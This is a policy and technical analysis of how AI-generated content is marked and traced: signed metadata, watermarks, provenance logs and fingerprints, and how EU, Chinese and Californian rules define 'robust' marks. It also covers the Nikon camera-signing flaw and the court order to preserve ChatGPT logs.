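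Text loses its signed metadata when someone copies it out of a file. Pasting a paragraph from a signed PDF into an email transfers only the characters. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* distinguishes "containerised" text, such as a PDF or a Word document, from free-form text, which is a bare sequence of characters. The Code treats free-form text as unable to carry metadata and accepts a watermark alone, although C2PA has extended its format to plain text, according to IPTC.

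*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most upload paths also strip credentials. Publishers can prevent some of this loss, because most image delivery networks have a setting that preserves metadata. But a website that makes several sizes of each picture also has to sign each size. IPTC describes the metadata as "removable by design", because many tools have legitimate reasons to remove it, and forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and users' control of their own files. That is a sensible way to design a file format, but a provider would struggle to explain to a regulator how its metadata alone could be robust.

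In two tests from October 2025, little of the information reached viewers. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was not real. The news site Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled about 30% of them. Both tests predate the EU's marking duty.

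A platform can also show a label without preserving the signed record behind it. LinkedIn places a small "cr" icon on images with valid credentials, and clicking it shows which tool signed the file. But IPTC found that the copy of the image LinkedIn serves has no credential in it, so nobody can download it and check it independently. If someone reposts that copy elsewhere, the next platform has no credential to read. TikTok reads credentials at upload and automatically labels content whose metadata show that it is AI-generated. On both platforms, viewers have to rely on the platform's reading of the credential.

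### Finding a lost record again

A provider can keep a copy of each manifest in an online database and embed that copy's identifier in the content as an invisible watermark. If the metadata disappears, a checking tool reads the identifier from the watermark and retrieves the manifest. A fingerprint can also be used to recover the manifest, without altering the content. The tool computes the fingerprint of the stripped copy and searches the database for a close match. C2PA calls these links soft bindings, and it calls a credential that has one a Durable Content Credential.

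The recovered record is weaker evidence than the original. Its hash was computed from the original file, so it will not match a recompressed copy. The link between the record and the copy now depends on the watermark or the fingerprint, and both use statistical matching that can be wrong. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail with each manifest so that a person can compare it with the copy.

Anyone who wants to look up a record also needs to know whose watermark to look for. Companies keep their watermarking methods secret because publishing a method makes the mark easier to defeat, so a checking tool has to query one company's service after another. Adobe has published its TrustMark watermark, so any tool can read it, but it protects only against accidental loss. One proposal puts an open watermark on top of a secret one, and the open mark only shows which company's detector to use.

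The EU's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) would have made such links compulsory. It would have required metadata to include an identifier that a watermark or fingerprint could refer to, and images, audio and video to carry a publicly readable watermark with an identifier for the metadata. The final text has neither requirement. A public signpost is now one of several ways to make detectors work together by 2 February 2027, and it only has to show which detector to use. A signatory can therefore apply both signed metadata and a watermark without providing a way to get from the watermark to the lost metadata. The watermark will still show that the content came from AI, but the time, the tool and the editing history may be gone.

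### A camera that signed an AI image

The mathematics of signatures is sound, but a camera can still sign an image it did not photograph, as happened in the best-documented failure. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released software for its Z6III camera with a service for signing photographs. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw, and Nikon confirmed it on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack later got the camera to sign a wholly AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports. The camera signed the picture with its own key, which nobody had stolen.

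Suspending the service stopped new cameras from receiving certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing. Nikon then revoked every certificate it had issued and told customers that even the credentials on their genuine photographs could no longer serve as evidence of origin.

The revocation had less effect than it should have, because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. Horshack's fakes passed the check unless the user changed a setting, and heise online's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted them. Horshack asked the developers of a widely used open-source tool to change the default.

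Someone could also get an image generator's service to sign a genuine photograph, which would then be falsely marked as AI-generated. A duty to keep private keys secret would not prevent this, just as it would not have prevented Nikon's failure, in which the key never left the camera. The provider would also have to control what its system signs, and be able to revoke a certificate in a way that checking tools detect.

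### When the metadata and the watermark disagree

A file can carry valid credentials that do not mention AI and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 images with an open-weight model and added an invisible watermark to each. They then produced versions with credentials that recorded only an edit in a photo program. The credentials passed validation, but the watermark detector identified the images as AI-generated. C2PA's specification allows this because it does not require signers to disclose that content came from AI.

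The researchers proposed reading the two results together. Their combined check classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including images they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The perfect score is less impressive because they had applied the watermark themselves and knew which pattern to search for. They also signed with certificates they had made themselves, so a tool that consulted the Trust List would have reported the credentials as valid but not trusted.

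The contradiction is real, though, and the researchers knew of no working system that checked for it. A combined check can show that two marks conflict, but not which is wrong. The signer may have hidden the use of AI, or somebody may have added a forged watermark to a real photograph. A tool that stops at the first valid mark will report one of these answers with unwarranted confidence.

### China's fixed fields and the Code's open wording

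China's mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, settles most questions of format in advance. A provider must write a field named "AIGC" (for AI-generated content) into the file's metadata, with seven entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-generated, 2 if it may be, 3 if a platform suspects it |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the service that generated the content |
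| ProduceID | That service's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode1 | Space for the service's own security data, for example to protect the content and the mark |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributes the content |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Space for the platform's own security data |

The platform entries exist because Chinese platforms have their own duty to check and add to the metadata. An inspector can open any file and see whether the field is there, and any company's software can read another company's marks. But the standard does not require the metadata to be signed. A provider may put integrity data in the reserved space. If it does not, anyone can edit the entries or copy them into another file, and the change will not show.

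The EU's Code emphasizes security and does not prescribe a metadata format. Under Sub-measure 1.1.1, signatories must record whether content is AI-generated or manipulated whenever the file format supports metadata. They must sign this information in a tamper-evident way and time-stamp it if the system knows the time. They must also protect their private keys, except where that is impossible, as in software that runs on a user's own computer. This exception is hard to avoid because whoever controls the computer may be able to extract the key, so signatures from such software prove little.

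The Code requires the record to state only that AI made or altered the content. It encourages providers to add the names of the system and the company and the time of generation, all of which California requires.

Sub-measure 1.1.1 does not name C2PA or any other standard, and its wording does not rule out other ways of signing and time-stamping a record. IPTC, which promotes C2PA to its members, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the sub-measure's criteria. In practice, the choice is narrow because the Code also requires signatories to adopt established metadata standards so that anyone can read the marks. A provider that invented its own format would have trouble meeting that requirement.

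An international standard would give lawmakers a more neutral name to cite. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has taken up Content Credentials as a draft, ISO/DIS 22144. *Authenticity of information*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, dates the draft to January 2025. ISO's catalogue entry, *Authenticity of Information*, lists it as in the enquiry phase, when members comment and vote. ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, reviewed the draft and voted no. In its comments, *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, it nonetheless found the technical details fine and asked for a check on the versions of other standards the draft cites.

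The C2PA specification keeps changing, which makes it difficult to mandate by law. C2PA issued version 2.2 in May 2025 and had reached 2.4 by July 2026. A law that required the ISO text would tie providers to an older edition, perhaps without later security fixes, until someone updated it. A law that required "the current C2PA specification" would let a private consortium change legal requirements. The Code's open wording avoids both problems but leaves some uncertainty for any provider that wants to do something different.

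### WITNESS's privacy objections

Signed metadata can endanger people because it can record who made what, when and with which tool. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people document abuses on video, raised this in its comments on the second draft of the Code in March 2026. The draft had privacy wording for watermarks and logs, but none for signed metadata, which WITNESS considered the most widely applicable kind of mark. WITNESS thought the EU's data protection law did not fill the gap, because people disagree about what counts as personal data in signed metadata. Countries without such a law might also copy the Code.

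WITNESS asked for three changes to the draft Code. Metadata should contain no personally identifying information by default. Signatories should be free to delete personal details from existing records, since the draft told them to retain metadata and so could put a company in breach for protecting someone. The Code should also separate information about systems (the tools, models and operations used) from information about people, so that the system information could be compulsory while personal information stayed protected. The draft had made the whole history optional, and WITNESS suspected this was partly to protect privacy.

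The final Code partly meets the first request. Sub-measure 1.1.1 now encourages richer metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If such information is strictly necessary or a user asks for it, it must comply with EU data protection law, and the Code encourages signatories to store it apart from the AI mark. This protection is limited because the Code only recommends excluding private information, and the compulsory part only repeats existing law.

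The final text's rules on deletion allow good-faith changes that keep metadata accurate and working, and other "specific legitimate processing", such as security audits and research. Removing a person's name to protect them would probably qualify, but WITNESS had asked for certainty on this point and the Code does not list it. The third request failed, so information about the system's name and operations remains optional, although signatories must make best efforts to retain metadata marks already on the files they process.

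WITNESS's distinction between systems and people is useful but imperfect. An exact time and a unique content number describe only the system, yet a provider that keeps account records could use them to find the user. Still, a mark that identifies AI output needs much less personal data than a credential on a news photograph, because a reader can recognise a synthetic picture from the generator's signature alone, while an editor may have to know who took a picture of a massacre before trusting it.

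## Provenance logs and fingerprints: checking content against a record

Watermarks and signed metadata both travel with the content, so anyone who holds a copy can try to remove them. A provider can avoid this by keeping its own record of what its system produced. When somebody asks whether a paragraph or a picture came from that system, the provider searches the record. The file contains no mark to remove, and keeping the record doesn't change the output.

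### Copies, hashes and fingerprints

The simplest record holds a verbatim copy of every output. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* calls this logging. A provider that doesn't want to keep readable text can store only a hash of each output, a short string like the one that ties a Content Credential to its file. To check a disputed text, the provider hashes it and looks for a match among the stored hashes. The search is fast, and two different texts almost never produce the same hash.

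A hash only matches an exact copy, though. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into an unrelated-looking one that begins 185f8db3. The lookup therefore fails if a student changes one comma in a ten-page essay, or if an email program turns straight quotation marks into curly ones. If the provider hashes each sentence separately, the changed comma breaks only one match, but light rewording throughout still defeats the search.

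Fingerprints tolerate small changes. One simple kind shrinks a picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares and records whether each square is brighter than the average, which gives 64 zeros and ones. Recompressing the picture flips few of these digits. The software counts the digits that differ between two fingerprints and treats a small number as a match. Cropping shifts the picture against the grid and can flip many digits, so practical systems use more elaborate fingerprints. The Code suggests fingerprints for images, sound and video, and direct logging for text.

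### The 2023 retrieval experiments

A reworded paragraph can keep its meaning while losing most of its exact phrases, so a search for edited text needs another measure of similarity. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that the provider turn every output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If y′ is the vector of the disputed text and yᵢ is the vector of stored output number i, the score is the closest match anywhere in the record:

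score = maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

An unaltered copy scores 1. The provider reports a match when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more reworded text but also flags more human writing that happens to resemble something in the record. The researchers also tried BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives more weight to rare ones.

They had three language models write 300-token answers to questions, then had a separate model reword the answers heavily. The table gives the share of reworded answers that each method detected at a false-positive rate of 1%. The record held 3,000 answers from the model under test.

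| Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark from 2023 | 55.8% | 51.4% | not tested |
| OpenAI's style-based classifier | 32.7% | 21.6% | 38.1% |
| Search of the record by meaning | 87.7% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| Search of the record by shared words | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% |

The word search did better than the more sophisticated search by meaning, probably because rewording leaves names and technical terms in place. Both easily beat the watermark. Searching a record is also not subject to the theoretical limit on detecting AI text by its style, since its accuracy does not depend on how human the text sounds.

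A record could also cover many answers that fall below the Code's 200-token threshold for watermarking. In a record of two million texts, the word search found fewer than a quarter of reworded passages when they were only about 20 words long. It found more as passages got longer, and most of that improvement came by 50 tokens.

Repeated rewording does more damage to this kind of search. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* cites a result in which five successive rounds cut the search's accuracy by 75%. The survey adds that it is unclear whether the final texts kept the original meaning. If they did not, the search was arguably right to find no match.

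### How false matches grow with the record

Krishna and colleagues also enlarged the record from one million texts to 15 million, keeping the false-positive rate at 1%. The share of reworded texts found fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages in the style of Project Gutenberg's books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% for passages in the style of Wikipedia. The drop for Wikipedia-style passages is more worrying because a commercial chatbot's record would be far larger than 15 million texts. OpenAI put its users in the hundreds of millions in a June filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). If only 100 million of them received one answer a day, the company would pass 15 million answers in under four hours.

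The simple picture fingerprint shows why the size of the record matters. If the 64 digits of two unrelated pictures were random, the chance that they differed in ten places or fewer would be about one in 100 million. An unrelated photograph would then have a 1% chance of matching at least one picture in a record of a million. In a record of 100 billion, roughly the scale that SynthID has reached, it would match about a thousand. If the provider accepted no more than five differing digits, fewer than one unrelated photograph in twenty would match, but the check would miss more edited copies. Longer fingerprints improve these figures. The figures are worse for real pictures, which are far from random and often look alike, as many photographs of sunsets do.

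Search speed is a bigger obstacle than storage to checking text against a log of AI output. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's outputs would fill about five terabytes a month, and that one search at that scale would take 130 seconds on a laptop. A teacher checking one suspicious essay could wait that long, but a platform checking every upload would need much faster search.

No large provider appears to have published error rates for a search over all its outputs, and recent research on scale mostly concerns watermarks. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) analyses schemes that give each user a separate identity in the watermark, and finds that false positives can grow uncontrollably when there are many identities or the text is short. Similarly, each output stored in a log is another chance for a false match with text that the provider's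 system did not generate.

When few documents are marked, mass screening with any kind of detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) gives the example of a million documents, of which one in a thousand carries a watermark. A detector that finds 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will produce about 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones. At the 1% false-positive rate in the retrieval experiments, and with 97% detection, fewer than one alarm in eleven would be correct. A provider's record is much better suited to checking a single disputed item that somebody already has reason to suspect.

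### What a match shows

A disputed result is easier to check with a record than with a watermark, because the provider can set the disputed text beside the stored one and let a person compare them, while a watermark detector gives a score. A person would dismiss many false matches at a glance. But the stored text may belong to another customer, so the provider may not be free to show it to anyone outside the company.

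A true match shows that the system output those words, but not that it composed them. Suppose someone pastes a colleague's essay into a chatbot and asks it to correct the commas. The record will contain the essay almost word for word, and a later search will attribute it to the machine. Someone could do this deliberately to discredit an honest writer, much as a forger might put a watermark on a real photograph. A timestamp in the record would clear the writer if the essay had appeared in public earlier. The prompt would also clear them, but the Code limits logging to outputs, so a signatory's provenance log should not contain the prompt.

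Watermark detectors tend to miss predictable content, but checking it against a record produces false positives. The record will contain AI-generated standard definitions and five-line programs, which will match the work of anyone who wrote the same thing independently.

Finding no match proves as little as finding no mark, and the provider may also have deleted the entry since.

### Dependence on the provider

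Only the provider can search its record. A newspaper that doesn't know which chatbot wrote a suspicious document would have to ask every provider to search, and each additional search increases the chance of a false match.

The newspaper would also have to show the document to each company. The Code's Sub-measure 2.1.3 therefore requires signatories to delete content submitted for checking right after the check, and encourages them to accept, where feasible, a derivative that does not reveal the content's meaning. Someone can send a hash or picture fingerprint instead of the file, but a search for reworded text needs the text's words or meaning, so the most private kind of query is also the easiest to defeat.

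A log can be lost when the company that keeps it closes. The company can give its watermark key and detector to somebody else, since they are small and contain no customer's writing, but a log is an archive of what its system wrote for customers. Under Sub-measure 2.1.4, a signatory that stops offering its own detection tools without a replacement must make them available to the market surveillance authorities, with confidentiality safeguards. The Code does not make clear whether those tools include an optional log. If they do, the authorities would receive a large store of private text; otherwise, nobody could check old content against the log.

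### Privacy and confidential text

A log is useful only while the provider keeps it, and existing privacy practice favours early deletion. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes its normal rules. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. It also removes developers' API inputs and outputs after 30 days, and it never logs them for some businesses with "zero data retention" agreements. A log kept under these rules could not be used to settle a dispute that arose more than two months after a developer's output was generated, and it would contain nothing from the zero-retention customers.

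Keeping only outputs gives limited privacy protection, because outputs repeat what people put in. A reporter who asks a chatbot to summarise an interview with a whistleblower gets a summary that may identify the whistleblower. A lawyer's translated contract is as confidential as the original. If the provider stores hashes or fingerprints instead of text, a thief cannot simply read the contents, but even a search that answers only yes or no can leak information. Krishna and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. Someone who suspects a merger could submit plausible sentences about it and see whether the record contains anything similar.

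People may also use provenance logs for other purposes. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegation concerns existing chat logs, but a provenance log would hold much the same material.

### The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

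Courts can also override a deletion policy. The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order included data that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data covered by legal rights of erasure. A few days later the court refused to reconsider, saying it was too early to judge proportionality.

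The order covered ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team versions and the programming interface. The software developer Simon Willison noted that it also applied to supposedly temporary chats. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions or zero-retention customers, whose data OpenAI had never stored. OpenAI objected that the order disregarded its users' privacy decisions and that no evidence justified such a broad order.

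On 9 October 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to continue preserving the outputs of accounts linked to website domains that the publishers had identified. OpenAI says that a small legal and security team controls the remaining data, from April to September 2025, and that it can use them only to meet legal obligations.

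For more than four months, a court in New York decided how long OpenAI kept the deleted chats of many users, including Europeans. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to expect similar orders and build systems that can suspend deletion for particular users or regions. A provider that starts a log to comply with a marking law should assume that litigants in unrelated cases will request its contents.

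The dispute has also raised the question of how easily OpenAI can search what it stores. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction the company for allegedly deleting conversation logs and concealing search tools, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They allege that OpenAI had a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations and spotted copied passages in ChatGPT's output with a Bloom filter, a compact table that shows whether an item is probably on a list, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. If the allegations are true, OpenAI could already compare outputs with a list of known text, although this tool would miss reworded passages because it looks for exact matches.

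### Sub-measure 1.1.3 of the EU Code

Under Sub-measure 1.1.3 of the Code, signatories "may" add logging and fingerprinting to the required marks where appropriate, after considering privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of working at scale. A log can help a signatory meet the four quality requirements of Article 50(2) or make detection cheaper. The Code does not accept a log or fingerprints alone as sufficient, which is consistent with the article's requirement that outputs be "marked".

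A signatory that keeps a log must limit it to outputs, secure it, comply with EU data protection law, and respect media freedom and the protection of journalists' sources. The sub-measure rules out any general commitment to log or monitor prompts. Users must have access to the logging policy and be able to control what the provider logs, how it stores the data, who has access and how long it keeps them. The provider must set limited retention periods and delete logged outputs as soon as they have served their purpose.

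These are good privacy rules, but they make the log a poor safeguard against deception. Someone who generates a fake statement by a minister can use the same controls as the reporter with a whistleblower, and has a stronger reason to switch logging off. The duty to delete is also hard to apply to provenance records, because a dispute about a picture can arise years after it was made. Signatories must decide how long to keep records, and the Code gives no figure.

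### China's six-month logs

China's rules require a log in one situation, when a provider supplies output without a visible label at a user's request. Article 9 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's labelling Measures allows this if the provider's user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

English versions differ on what those logs contain. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an unofficial translation in an online archive of AI policy, mentions only "the relevant logs". The Chinese text, *人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*, specifies logs "such as" information about the recipient (提供对象信息等相关日志) but does not mention keeping the content itself. Article 9 therefore requires the provider to be able to show who received unlabelled output, but not to store copies or fingerprints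 for checking a disputed file.

This fits the purpose Chinese officials give for the system. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarises a February 2026 article by Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at the regulator. Yu presents labelling as a way to establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. The Code's optional log, by contrast, serves only to check whether a signatory's system produced the content, and the Code's privacy rules limit what the log could reveal about the user.

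The Chinese log also depends on the mark in the file. Article 9 waives only the visible label, so the file must still carry the metadata mark with its content number. An investigator with an intact file could take that number to the provider, which could use it to find the recipient if its logs record both. A screenshot does not carry the metadata, so an investigator who has only a screenshot has no number to look up. A watermark might still identify the provider, but the Measures encourage watermarks without requiring them. Article 9 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, so a provider need not have any record of an unlabelled video that surfaces in the seventh month.

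## What "robust" can mean in a legal rule

Each of the three kinds of mark has a weak point that is easy to exploit, so defenders of a law requiring "robust" marks have to answer the objection that no such law can achieve much.

### The argument that cheap removal makes marking pointless

The argument rests on the premise that marking laws aim to expose deception. Marks are easy to remove, so people who intend to deceive will remove them. Only harmless content that needs no warning, such as birthday cards and product pictures, will stay marked.

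The premise about the aim is too narrow. The recitals of the EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* name not only fraud and impersonation but also misinformation, which people often spread in good faith. Suppose someone generates a picture of a shark swimming along a flooded motorway as a joke. A friend reposts it without comment, and by the tenth repost people believe it. Nobody in this chain wants to remove the mark, but it can be lost when an app recompresses the picture or someone takes a screenshot. A mark that survived such handling would have helped.

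*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a study of marking policy in the US and the EU, makes a more damaging criticism of the same premise. People committed fraud, spread disinformation and plagiarised long before generative AI, and lawmakers rarely explain how marks would reduce these harms. A mark shows where content came from but not whether it is true. Of the harms they list, the researchers consider only one unique to AI, the damage to models that train on earlier models' output. Marks could help developers filter out such content without cooperation from deceivers, but no bill or law in the study seemed to have this purpose.

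It is mostly true that marks are easy to remove, though the difficulty depends on the mark. Taking a screenshot removes the metadata but usually leaves an image watermark in place. Removing the watermark takes more skill and computing power, but once somebody packages an attack as a free tool, later users can do it with almost no effort. The interest in removers for Claude's watermark suggests that people would use such tools.

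The next step in the argument is that deceivers will remove the marks. This assumes that they know about the marks, care about them and can tell when they are gone. A professional disinformation team meets all three conditions, and it can also avoid marks altogether by using an open-weight model that doesn't add them. A customer who generates a photograph of a broken vase to get a refund may meet none of them. Suppose 1,000 customers try this, 600 leave the mark alone, and the shop's detector finds 95% of the intact marks. The shop then catches 570 people. The figure of 600 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real share, although the whole argument depends on it.

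Marks on harmless content are also useful because they let a platform such as TikTok label uploads automatically, so an honest user doesn't have to remember. California will require large platforms to detect and display such data from 1 January 2027, under provisions the state revised in September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026).

Marking therefore won't stop determined deceivers, but it may still be useful when deceivers are careless, users are honest, or people pass content on without checking. In these situations, accidental loss of the mark matters more than deliberate removal.

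### Effects of missing labels on trust

Marking could also do harm, because people who get used to seeing AI labels may take a missing label as a sign that content is genuine. Psychologists have found a similar pattern with fact-checking warnings, called the implied truth effect, in which readers find posts without a warning more credible when other posts carry one. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) raises the concern that readers may also assume an unlabelled article is human-written and trust it more, even if it is false.

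These findings concern visible labels rather than marks, but they matter for marking laws because platforms use marks to decide what to label. A platform that relies on marks will leave AI content unlabelled whenever the mark is gone.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested how labels on AI-made images affect people's judgment of social media posts. They showed 24 simulated posts to 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Half the posts had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, and within each half the captions were equally often true and false. Participants judged whether the claim in each post was true. A control group saw no labels, and another group saw a label on every AI-made image. A further group saw faulty labeling, in which a third of the AI-made images had no label and a third of the human-made images had one.

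Labels helped with the posts they were meant for, which were false claims with AI-made images. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants in the groups that saw labels were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and less likely to believe true claims with AI-made images. The researchers' statistical model implies that accuracy on these claims fell by about three and five percentage points, respectively.

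Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse than the control group at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 against the control group's 0.47, on a scale where 0 is guessing, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Judging by the model's estimates, the group with the faulty system was also no better than the control group at rejecting false claims with AI-made images. If so, the benefit disappeared once a third of the AI images had lost their labels, although the wrong labels on human-made images may have contributed.

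These effects are all small, and the setting was artificial because the researchers had told participants to look for false claims, which people scrolling through a feed rarely do. A similar experiment with news headlines found no increase in belief in unlabelled items. The wording of the label may also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that labels stating only that AI made a post reduce belief in misleading posts but barely change whether people intend to engage with them. Labels that warn of possible harm do more to discourage sharing.

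Stronger marks would not prevent the most worrying of these effects. A genuine photograph with a false caption has no AI output to mark, and the more reliably AI images are labeled, the more reason readers have to find a missing label reassuring. Höltervennhoff and colleagues want platforms to explain that a label indicates origin, not falsehood. That seems worth doing but may not be enough, because the implied truth effect persisted in the fact-checking experiments even when participants were given an explanation.

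### What a mark has to withstand

Lawyers and engineers use "robust" for at least three properties. A mark can survive ordinary processing, resist forgery, or resist removal by someone willing to spend a stated amount of money or time or accept a stated loss of quality. Resistance to removal needs these limits because the impossibility theorem rules out resistance to someone with no limits, at least where its premises hold.

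| Kind of mark | Ordinary processing | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical watermark in images | Usually survives common edits | Researchers have removed several with freely available models | Possible for most designs |
| Statistical watermark in text | Survives light editing of long passages, but not translation | A paraphrase by another model is often enough | Possible for most designs |
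| Signed metadata | Rarely survives screenshots, copying of text or uploads | Costs nothing | Hard without control of the signing system |
| Provenance log | Record stays intact, and a search tolerates moderate changes to the copy | Outsiders cannot delete the record, but heavy rewording defeats the search | Someone can have the system repeat another person's text |

A mark's ability to survive ordinary processing can conflict with its resistance to forgery. The hash that ties signed metadata to a file makes forgery hard, but it no longer matches once someone recompresses the file. A text watermark tolerates small changes, so it remains when someone deletes the word "not" from a marked statement, and the provider's mark is then attached to a claim that its system never made. Using both signed metadata and a watermark on the same image helps, but only if someone checks both.

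Forgery deserves more attention than legislators give it, because a forged mark can hurt an innocent person. Fábrega and colleagues point out that someone who has collected enough marked content can forge most existing marks. A company whose watermark turns up in an offensive image may therefore have had nothing to do with it. A company also could not use most watermarks to prove that it did make an image, because someone can construct a key afterwards that appears to match any given picture. Identifying who put a watermark in an image therefore takes evidence beyond the detector's result.

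### Measure 3.3 of the EU Code

Measure 3.3 of the Code is much more specific than Article 50(2), which uses the word "robust" without defining it. Signatories must ensure that their marking and detection, taken together, are robust to "typical processing operations", which the Code groups as follows:

| Group | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|
| Changes that leave the parts of the content in place | Added noise, recompression, screenshots, voice enhancement, replaced words, a new file format |
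| Changes that shift the parts | Cropping, rotation, mirroring, time stretching, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back |
| Passage through the physical world | Printing and scanning, playing and re-recording sound, filming a screen |

Detection must also withstand local changes, such as a blurred face.

The list settles what counts as normal use, so a signatory cannot dismiss a screenshot as an exotic attack. But the measure doesn't specify how severe each operation is. Cropping can remove a thin border or nine tenths of a picture, and the Code states only that the distortion varies with the settings. It sets no minimum detection rate after any operation, and Measure 3.2, on reliability, requires "low error rates" without a figure. Each signatory decides how strict its own tests are, at least until recognised benchmarks exist.

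It is surprising that the list includes paraphrasing and translation, because text watermarks survive both poorly and the Code requires no second mark on free-form text. On a literal reading, no signatory with a chatbot would comply. The words "to the extent technically feasible" excuse them, but a requirement that everyone fails and is excused from meeting gives providers little guidance.

The structure works better for images. Signatories must meet the quality requirements with all their marks combined, not with each technique separately, so a system can still comply if a screenshot destroys its metadata but the watermark survives.

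The Code treats deliberate attacks differently. Signatories must ensure that robustness against copying, removal, regeneration and modification "is assessed", and they choose which threats are plausible for their type of content. This wording does not require their marks to withstand the attacks. However, the measure's opening sentence commits signatories to maintain performance under both common alterations and attacks, as far as feasible, and the Commission's Guidelines include deliberate attack in their definition of a robust solution. A signatory that tests its marks against attacks and records poor results has probably kept the specific commitment, but it is less clear whether it has met Article 50(2).

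Signatories must measure robustness to malicious behaviour by the ability to verify a mark's integrity, meaning whether someone has tampered with it to misrepresent the content's origin. This measure suits forgery and altered metadata but not clean removal, which leaves no mark to verify. Signatories must also use the same error rates as for reliability, which would show how often removal succeeds. A careful signatory should report both, since a system could detect altered records very well and still miss every image whose mark has been removed.

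### California's "extraordinarily difficult to remove"

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires the hidden disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". It sets the same standard for the visible label that providers must offer their users. That is odd, because anyone can crop out a small caption, and a label that nobody could remove would have to cover most of the picture.

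The phrase sounds far stricter than "robust", but it directly addresses only one of the three properties. It probably covers ordinary loss, since a disclosure that disappears on upload is hardly permanent. It does not cover forgery, because a mark that anyone could copy onto a genuine photograph might still be extraordinarily difficult to remove. The section also doesn't state for whom removal must be difficult, and a task that most phone users can't do can take an engineer ten minutes.

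California's qualifier gives providers less room than Article 50(2), which lets them take the cost of implementation into account. The durability requirement mentions only technical feasibility, although an earlier item in the same list, on what information the disclosure must convey, is limited to what is "technically feasible and reasonable". The legislature evidently could have included reasonableness in the durability requirement but did not. On that reading, a provider could not defend a weak mark by showing that a stronger one was expensive.

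The hidden disclosure must also follow widely accepted industry standards, which for files points towards C2PA metadata. A provider that used only metadata would meet this requirement but fail the durability test, because anyone can strip metadata and a feasible alternative exists for images. Using metadata and a watermark together is the natural way to satisfy both, though the section never says so. Fábrega and colleagues object that a watermark may not have room for all the information California requires. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the section allows the disclosure to convey the information through a link to a permanent website, so a watermark could carry just a short identifier. The law also does not cover text, where watermarks have the least room.

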